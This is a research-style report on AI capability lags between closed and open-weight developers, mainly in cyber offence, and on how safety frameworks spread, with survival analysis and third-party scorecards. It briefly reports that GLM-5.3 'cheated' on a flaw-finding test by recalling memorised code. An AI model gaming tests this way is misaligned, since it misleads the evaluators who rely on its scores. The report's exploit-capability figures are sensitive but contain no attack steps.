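AISI and Epoch used different tests and measured the lag differently, so the apparent narrowing of the cyber lag until July 2026 and its widening by October may not be a real trend. AISI measures the lag from the release of the closed model that the follower matches. Epoch's general measure starts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the follower, which may come months after that model's release. On the same data, AISI's method usually gives a longer lag.

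Comparing tests of the same follower model gives a clearer view of the test's effect. Several groups tested GLM-5.3 on hacking in the autumn of 2026, and their results imply quite different lags.

Anthropic's results, reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), suggest a lag of about four months. On a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, an April model that had made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, did so in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has argued that the model's release was dangerous, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be valuable.

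The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, and that it followed a progression that began in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right closed model to compare it with, GLM-5.3 lagged by about eight months.

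In November, the Israeli company A Security found no lag behind closed models. It ran seven models in its own hacking system, on web applications built for the test so that no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted flaws in every run, more than any closed model. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run, level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model.

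But the test included closed models only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic. The system also told each model where to look, which removed some of the planning that the cyber ranges measure. The evidence suggests that open-weight models have caught up at finding ordinary flaws in web applications when a good tool directs them, but still trail closed models by months at long or difficult attacks.

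For a specific threat, what the follower can do may matter more than how far it trails the leader. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These attacks would be just as serious if the best closed models were two years ahead.

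### Lags between closed developers

Open-weight figures leave out most of the competition that the race to the top is about, because the companies Anthropic hopes to influence (OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) mainly keep their best models closed. Epoch's index has no published lag for these companies, but its scores and release dates are enough to calculate one. The table below shows how long each company took to reach two levels that a rival had set.

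| Developer | Time to reach GPT-5's score (150.00, August 2025) | Time to reach Gemini 3 Pro's score (153.45, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | 0.8 months (GPT-5.2) |
| Google | 3.4 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | Leader |
| Anthropic | 6.0 months (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.6 months (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Meta | 8.0 months (Muse Spark) | 4.6 months (Muse Spark) |

Anthropic's six-month lag depends on the strict rule. Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.11 points of GPT-5 after 3.6 months, and that gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The exact ranking of the companies is therefore unreliable, but the rough size of the lags is still informative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were typically weeks to a few months apart, and they took turns in the lead. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that scored within a point of each other.

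Meta had been much further behind. Its Muse Spark passed both levels when it came out in April 2026, reaching GPT-5's level only twelve days before an open-weight model did. By the backward-looking measure, however, Muse Spark was just two months behind the frontier at release. A company that rarely releases models can therefore look slow by one measure and quick by the other.

In cyber capability, the lag between closed developers can be shorter still. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and AISI counted both among the largest jumps it had observed. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved slightly more security puzzles than Mythos Preview (71 percent against 66) but did worse at building exploits (41 percent against 57). Even so, a rival model with comparable skills arrived within weeks, which leaves almost no time to copy a safeguard after seeing the leader use it.

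### What can distort the measurement

A developer can tune its model to public benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched models released about two months earlier. CAISI measured a lag of eight months, using benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them private. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 60.

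Memorisation is a related problem. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. Help Net Security reported that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the result in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the change by comparison, without much skill at finding flaws. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation makes their scores less reliable too and doesn't necessarily favour the followers.

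Leading models that stay private also make the lag look too short. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If the leader finishes a model in January but releases it in April, a lag measured from April is three months too short for risks that begin inside the company. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that another widely used composite measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is also somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier.

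A study that covers a short period can overstate or understate how far followers lag behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles. A frontier lab jumps ahead with an advance, then its rivals work out what it did and close the gap, until the next advance. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic models (models that carry out long tasks with tools). A study that covers only the end of an era will find a smaller lag than one that covers the beginning, even if nothing about the followers has changed.

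An average across subjects can hide a gap in the skill that matters. On three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored within about three percentage points of Mythos Preview, and on one of them it scored higher. On building browser exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Once most models get nearly full marks on a test, it no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones, and including many such tests in an average makes models look closer in capability than they are.

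Smaller choices in how the evaluator runs a model also affect its scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI did not optimise its setup for each open-weight model and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with months to prepare might get better performance from the same model.

The institutes also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities. This is the right way to compare capability, but the public can't use the closed models without those safeguards. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model than from a stronger closed one whose safeguards are working.

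Cyber capability is also much better measured than other dangerous capabilities. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but assessed whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. None of these studies measures the lag for help with biological weapons, the standard example of a harm that one unprotected model is enough to enable.

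### How followers catch up

Followers have kept within months of the frontier despite having far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Export controls on chips are one reason for the difference. To keep up, followers have to use their computing power more efficiently, and Epoch considers three ways to do so: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and learning from the leader's models.

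Epoch doubts that followers have an advantage in inventing new methods. Having less computing power may push them to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced notable ones. But testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models.

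#### Copying published and visible advances

Developers can save time just by knowing that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training computation. Earlier, within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with limited public information.

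These cases are good evidence that methods spread in months. They don't show that copying alone closes a tenfold gap in computing power, and Epoch thinks it doesn't. Frontier companies also read the academic literature and can copy from open-weight rivals. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might need about three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving its own model.

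#### Staff moves

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI. Others move from smaller organisations to richer ones. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for living costs. It does not measure how many months a typical move saves a lagging company, so the evidence that job moves matter to the spread of capability is mostly anecdotal.

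#### Distillation

Distillation, in the loose sense now common in the industry, means training a model on another model's outputs. A follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower must be able to query the stronger model but doesn't need its weights.

DeepSeek showed that distillation works by using outputs from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 and 33.8 percent. A very small model can therefore keep much of R1's ability in mathematics while losing most of its ability in science.

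Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can let a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. Distillation needs only a modest amount of data, since about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distill R1.

Claims that Chinese developers have distilled American models without permission are still allegations. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Google has alleged that someone prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn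 how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusation against Moonshot. The argument has some force, since a distilled model may do well on common tasks and poorly on those its teacher model rarely demonstrated. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put more effort into coding than into hacking, and a benchmark score can't establish where a model's training data came from. The accusers are also competitors or government officials with an interest in the matter.

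The leader can obstruct distillation more easily than the other routes, by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. This would lengthen the capability lag only somewhat, because followers would have to do some of the training themselves anyway. Epoch notes that developing good reasoning across many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

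#### Cheaper training

The computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls as methods improve. Epoch's table gives a rough idea of how fast. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later in December 2024, scored 133 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth as many. This implies that the computation needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 per year.

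The computation needed to reach a given score can appear to fall much faster over a shorter period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and scored 142.0. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the computation. Neither comparison isolates the effect of better algorithms, because the later models may have had better data or been trained on other models' outputs. The figures also leave out the experiments before a final training run, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on those experiments than on the run itself.

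Cheaper training may not bring followers any closer to the frontier, because leaders benefit from it too. But the level at which a capability becomes dangerous doesn't move with the frontier. Each time the cost of reaching that level falls, more developers can afford to reach it, so more followers need the safeguard even if the average lag stays the same.

A follower may not even need to train a new model from scratch. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), said that "every gain comes from post-training", which is further training of an existing base model. On an Anthropic benchmark for taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 solved 4 of 100 randomly sampled tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved. If Z.ai's account is right, an open-weight developer can add a dangerous skill in about two months.

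In April 2026, Epoch thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because chip production in China is hard to expand quickly. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap may be widening. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, disagrees, and told Fast Company Middle East that the gap between closed and open-weight models is shrinking drastically. The leading developers could also extend their lead by using their best models to speed up their own research. Epoch considered that effect modest in early 2026 but expected it to grow within a few years.

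## Dating when each lab adopted a safety practice

Evaluators can measure a capability lag by running the same tests on two models, but they have to work out an adoption lag from documents, which companies announce, publish, revise and rename on their own schedules. Two careful people can read the same documents and calculate lags that differ by a year. To make a measurement that others can check, evaluators need to define the practice narrowly, decide which event counts as adoption, find the date of that event for each developer, and keep developers that never adopted the practice in the calculation.

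### What counts as adoption

Months may pass between a company announcing a safety practice, publishing it and putting it into force, so the company's adoption lag depends on which step is counted. In May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published the first safety framework, Meta and fifteen other companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Meta published its own in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. Nobody outside Meta knows when its staff began to follow it.

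The exposure window depends on when a practice is in force, but there is little evidence for that date. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reported that, as of late 2025, Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented their frameworks and OpenAI was still doing so, while the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta was unclear. Some of this came from the companies' own survey answers. By July 2026, reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were calling xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

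Publication is the best event for dating a safety framework because outsiders can verify it. But if one of two companies took longer to put its framework into practice after publishing it, the lag between their publication dates will differ from the lag between the dates the frameworks took effect.

Even whether a company has published a framework can be unclear. The 2025 record lists Z.ai as having published one, but the 2026 index lists it as having none. It helps to define a framework strictly, as a public document, written for one company, that states which severe risks the company will look for and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that roughly fits this definition. It leaves out IBM, which only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI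 that runs on devices. Z.ai is also among the companies without a framework.

### The record for safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments are a ready-made list of developers to track. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024 and added more organisations on 7 February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe AI risks, and the original signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, observers generally credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with having such plans at the time of signing.

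| Developer | First published framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 (beta version) | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Magic, Naver | Mid-2024 | About 10 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | At most 18 |
| 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | None after 27 |
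| Mistral AI, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | None after 33 |

When the exact date of a framework is unknown, two sources can narrow it to a range, as with Nvidia's. An earlier edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already included xAI's draft but still listed Nvidia among the companies without a framework. A March review by METR (2025) covered Nvidia's framework. Nvidia therefore published it between the two, which is precise enough for a lag measured in months.

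The table shows five companies with frameworks at the end of 2024 and twelve a few months later. This agrees with the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which found that the number more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories have published a framework, and so have two of the four that joined later. None of the three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published one by the end of 2025. Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfill the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of it.

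The total has barely changed since. METR still counted twelve companies in December 2025, and GovAI's 2026 count was eleven besides Anthropic, which also makes twelve. In its July 2026 index of nine companies, which uses evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute found frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so they are not in the table above.

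Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, also signed a pledge in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A July 2025 update to the pledge asked companies to pay more attention to misuse in high-risk settings. Five more companies signed the update, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent.

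The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework came out the same month, 22 months after Anthropic's. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The lab meant it as a template for other developers. Under a narrow definition of a framework, neither this template nor the shared pledge counts as one for Z.ai or Alibaba.

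A company without a framework may still have other safety practices. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* has since reported curbs on cyber offence at Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. Each of these practices needs its own date, and none should be entered in the framework column.

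### Counting the developers that have not adopted

The eleven followers with a framework took 3, 8, 10, 10, 17 (six times) and 18 months to adopt one, an average of 13.7. This average understates the lag because it leaves out the eight companies without a framework, all of which have already taken more than 18 months.

The average lag among adopters is especially misleading early on. At the end of 2024, only four followers had published, and their average lag was about 8 months. By March 2025, the average had risen to nearly 14 months, only because slower companies had since published and were now included.

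Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, only that each survived at least until the last check-up. Statisticians call such observations censored, and survival analysis is the set of methods for using them. Here, "survival" means remaining without a framework. Mistral's final lag is unknown, but the analysis can still use the fact that it is more than 33 months.

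The most common method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. In each month when someone publishes, take the number of companies still under observation that had not yet published, n, and the number that publish that month, d. A fraction 1 − d/n of them remain without a framework. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimated share still without one after t months:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every month up to t

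(This S(t) is a share of companies. It is different from the S used earlier for the adoption lag.) For Anthropic's 19 followers among the Seoul signatories, the calculation goes as follows:

| Months after Anthropic | Still without a framework beforehand | Publish in this month | Share still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 18 | 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 17 | 2 | 79% |
| 17 | 15 | 6 | 47% |
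| 18 | 9 | 1 | 42% |

The median adoption lag is 17 months, the first month in which the share of companies that had not yet published fell to half or less. After month 18, that share stays at 42 percent. The median among adopters alone is also 17 months, because so many companies published just before the Paris summit, so the median by itself doesn't show that some companies never published. Any summary should therefore include both the median and the 42 percent.

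We can't calculate the true average lag because eight of the 19 followers had not published by their last check, but we can calculate a minimum. If all eight had published immediately after that check, the average over all 19 would have been 20 months. The true average must be higher, so the average over adopters alone is at least six months too low.

None of the followers has published a first framework since month 18. Up to then, they had spent a combined 295 months without a framework and published eleven, or about one for every 27 company-months. The eight remaining companies have since spent at least 84 more company-months without one, and at the earlier pace about three of them would have published by now. These numbers are small, and the Paris deadline probably inflated the earlier pace. Still, they give little reason to think the eight are merely late.

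Survival analysis also assumes that companies nobody has checked recently behave like the recently checked ones. The last check was in December 2025 for six of the eight companies and in June 2026 for the other two. If Mistral published a framework in month 40 and an analyst checked only Mistral and Z.ai, the method would count one adoption among two remaining companies and cut the share without a framework from 42 to 21 percent. In effect, it would assume that half of the six unchecked companies had adopted one too. Checking every developer on the same date would fix this.

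The result depends even more on which developers are included. The 20 signatories had all promised to publish a framework, so they are likely to be quicker than the industry as a whole. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba raises the median only to 18 months. Adding two more developers that have no framework would mean that fewer than half of the followers had adopted one, so there would be no median.

### What the twelve frameworks have in common

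So far, every framework has counted as the same practice, regardless of its contents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the contents of the twelve frameworks, using the versions current in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |
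| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The elements that appear in every framework are mostly general intentions. Fewer frameworks include the elements that commit a company to test properly or to stop. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements.

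The if-then structure of Anthropic's original policy requires at least a capability threshold and a condition for halting deployment. Only 7 of Anthropic's 19 followers have published a framework with both. The median lag is 17 months if we count any published framework, but it is undefined if we require both elements, because fewer than half of the followers have adopted them.

METR's comparison shows only what each framework contained at one time. A company may have added an element after the first version, so the framework's first publication date is only the earliest possible date for that element. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its second version, published in April 2026, added loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human direction. Meta's adoption date is therefore February 2025 for bioweapons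 but April 2026 for loss of control.

The frameworks also cover different risks. Eleven of the twelve address biological or chemical weapons in some form. Cohere's instead covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination, so it contains little about the dangers the other frameworks were mainly written to address.

An element of a safety framework can also be present but weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the median framework at a third of what a company could reach by adopting all its peers' leading practices.

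### How other practices compare

Documentation at release spread faster than frameworks, at least in its basic form. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a report on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Four months later, Anthropic and Meta released model cards with Claude 2 and Llama 2. But if the practice is defined as reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests for a flagship model, xAI didn't adopt it until August 2025, 29 months after OpenAI, and its report on Grok 4 came out more than a month after the model.

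External testing is harder to date because companies often don't say when it began or what the testers could see. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described tests by outside experts. Thirty-nine months later, the Future of Life Institute's index described external testing at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but found little of substance at most of the other five companies. On that evidence, three of the eight companies other than OpenAI had adopted the practice by then.

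According to the index, OpenAI indicated that external testing ended only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI can therefore count as an adopter of testing "before release" for misuse by the public, but not for dangers that begin when a model first exists.

Whistleblowing policies, which tell staff how to report safety concerns and protect them if they do, have spread most slowly. OpenAI made its policy public in October 2024. By June 2026, 20 months later, only one of the other eight companies in the index, Anthropic, had published one. In contrast, 20 months after Anthropic introduced the first safety framework, four of the other eight companies had adopted one. Comparing the practices at the same age accounts for newer ones having had less time to spread.

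OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish both a GPT-4-style system card and a whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic was the first to publish a framework. An analyst who always measures from Anthropic's adoption date would miss the practices that Anthropic adopted after another company.

### Errors in the dates

The most common mistake is to treat the date of a policy's latest version as its adoption date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the policy versions current in late 2025. OpenAI's was dated April 2025 and Anthropic's May 2025, so reading these as adoption dates would suggest that OpenAI adopted its policy first. But METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, beginning in September 2023.

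Renaming a policy makes it easier to misdate its adoption. Meta called its first policy the Frontier AI Framework and the 2026 version the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. An analyst who searched for the new title would date Meta's adoption to April 2026 and calculate a lag of 31 months instead of 17. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, last updated in March 2026, alongside its older policy. Accurate dating requires tracing each document back to its predecessor and not counting a second document as a second adoption.

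A smaller problem is whether to count drafts. xAI released a draft in February 2025, but the version listed in the 2026 index dates from August 2025. If only the later version counts, xAI's lag grows from 17 to 23 months, and the median for all 19 followers rises from 17 to 18 months. It is worth calculating the lags both ways and reporting the difference.

A lab can also publish a practice long after adopting it. Google DeepMind and Meta gave the Future of Life Institute some details of their whistleblowing arrangements, or had published related material, without publishing a full policy. If either company publishes one next year, the date will mark when outsiders could first read it, but staff may have had those protections for years. This matters less for a whistleblowing policy, because part of its purpose is to let outsiders hold the company to it. A security measure works just as well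 in private, so its publication date could be badly wrong as an adoption date.

Finally, the list of developers can change between two measurements. The Future of Life Institute recorded published frameworks at six of eight companies in late 2025 and at five of nine in July 2026. The share fell from 75 to 56 percent because the institute had reclassified Z.ai and added Mistral. The other five companies with frameworks still had them. The two dates can be compared by applying one definition to the same eight companies, which gives five of eight both times, and reporting Mistral separately.

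## Checking how much was adopted and whether it lasted

A company can publish a safety framework on time but promise very little in it, or promise a lot and withdraw those promises a year later. An evaluator can't detect either problem from the publication date, so they also have to check how much of a practice each company adopted, and for how long, to know whether it spread.

### How much the frameworks promise

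The most detailed check on content is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally:

- Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong.
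- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and which test results would show that a model has become dangerous.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and security, and whether the company checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 25 percent if it gives sparse details and 75 percent if it gives substantial ones. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a loose one such as "we may consider". SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can work out the effect of changing it.

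Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24 percent, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a high standard, taken from industries that have managed serious hazards for decades. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful for studying how practices spread. SaferAI does this with a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the companies on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 80 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20 and 60, their overall scores are 45 and 40, but the peer ceiling is 70.

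Across the 65 criteria, the peer ceiling is 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score, so even the top scorer has a lot to copy. On 16 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For example, G42 promises an outside audit every year, and the South Korean company Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. The larger developers could learn from these examples, but a company far from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it doesn't expect to have to act on them soon.

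### Practices that exist and practices nobody has developed

A company can miss points because it hasn't adopted a practice that a peer already follows, or because no company follows it. The peer ceiling separates these two cases. In the table below, the "unadopted" column is the distance from the median to the ceiling, and the "undeveloped" column is the distance from the ceiling to 100.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Unadopted | Undeveloped |
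|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |

Median scores for governance and risk analysis are about equally low, but more than two-thirds of the governance shortfall consists of practices that at least one company has already written into its framework, compared with about a quarter of the risk analysis shortfall. Only this part of each shortfall is a failure of spread, because followers can't copy a practice that no leader has.

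The governance practices are mostly familiar from banking and aviation. Anthropic has an executive who approves training and deployment decisions under its policy, and no other company scores above 25 percent for having one. OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. A rival could copy either arrangement by getting its board to approve it and paying a few salaries.

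Pressure from customers or legislators can close gaps in governance, but closing the gaps in risk analysis also requires research. No framework sets a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a rule that attackers must get past them in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. None states what probability of a given level of harm the company would consider too high. A company that wanted to set such limits would need to estimate the likelihood of rare catastrophes, and the methods for doing so may not exist yet.

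SaferAI offers this as one interpretation of its results, and some of the details don't fit it. All twelve frameworks score zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, although that promise requires no new invention. In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework set up a programme to look for new kinds of risk, but no company now scores above 10 percent on that criterion. When the only company with a practice drops it, the practice no longer counts towards the ceiling and looks as if nobody had developed it. An evaluator who wants to know what followers could have copied should therefore calculate the ceiling from the best version of each practice ever published.

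Followers can also look better when the leader weakens its framework, because the gap between the ceiling and the median shrinks even though nobody has improved. SaferAI's results don't yet show whether this happened in 2026, because they are based on the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy.

The scores measure what a document contains, so a company that sets a threshold far too high can score as well as one that sets it sensibly. A company may also do more or less than it publishes. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's commitments were more explicit, while the Future of Life Institute, which looks at more than documents, ranked Google DeepMind higher.

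### Grades from a panel of reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and gave letter grades for each domain they were assigned. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
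|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

This was the fourth edition since November 2024. If followers were catching up with Anthropic, the safest company, their grades should have risen towards its grade. Of the seven followers graded in both of the latest editions, only Meta's grade rose, and four companies' grades fell.

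Some of that decline may come from the index itself. The institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. xAI did not return the institute's survey for the first time, which left reviewers with less evidence in its favour. OpenAI's drop is also tiny, since a C+ begins at 2.3. If one reviewer had marked OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain, that would probably have been enough to keep its old grade. (One passage of the institute's own report still gives OpenAI a C+.)

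The domain grades are more useful than the overall grades for judging spread. In information sharing, Anthropic received a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, while no other company did better than a D+, so the leaders have practices that the others could copy. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, the best grade was a D+, so the industry would only reach a D+ even if every company matched the leaders.

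The grades depend on reviewers' judgment, which is hard to check. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could reflect agreement or an average of a B and a D. The evidence is mostly public, and the institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

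Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Mistral promised one in Seoul, and an open-weight developer can write one as easily as any other developer.

### Comparing conduct with a shared promise

Another approach is to check which companies kept a promise that many of them made in the same words. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, beginning in 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. It scores sixteen companies' public disclosures using a detailed guide based on those commitments.

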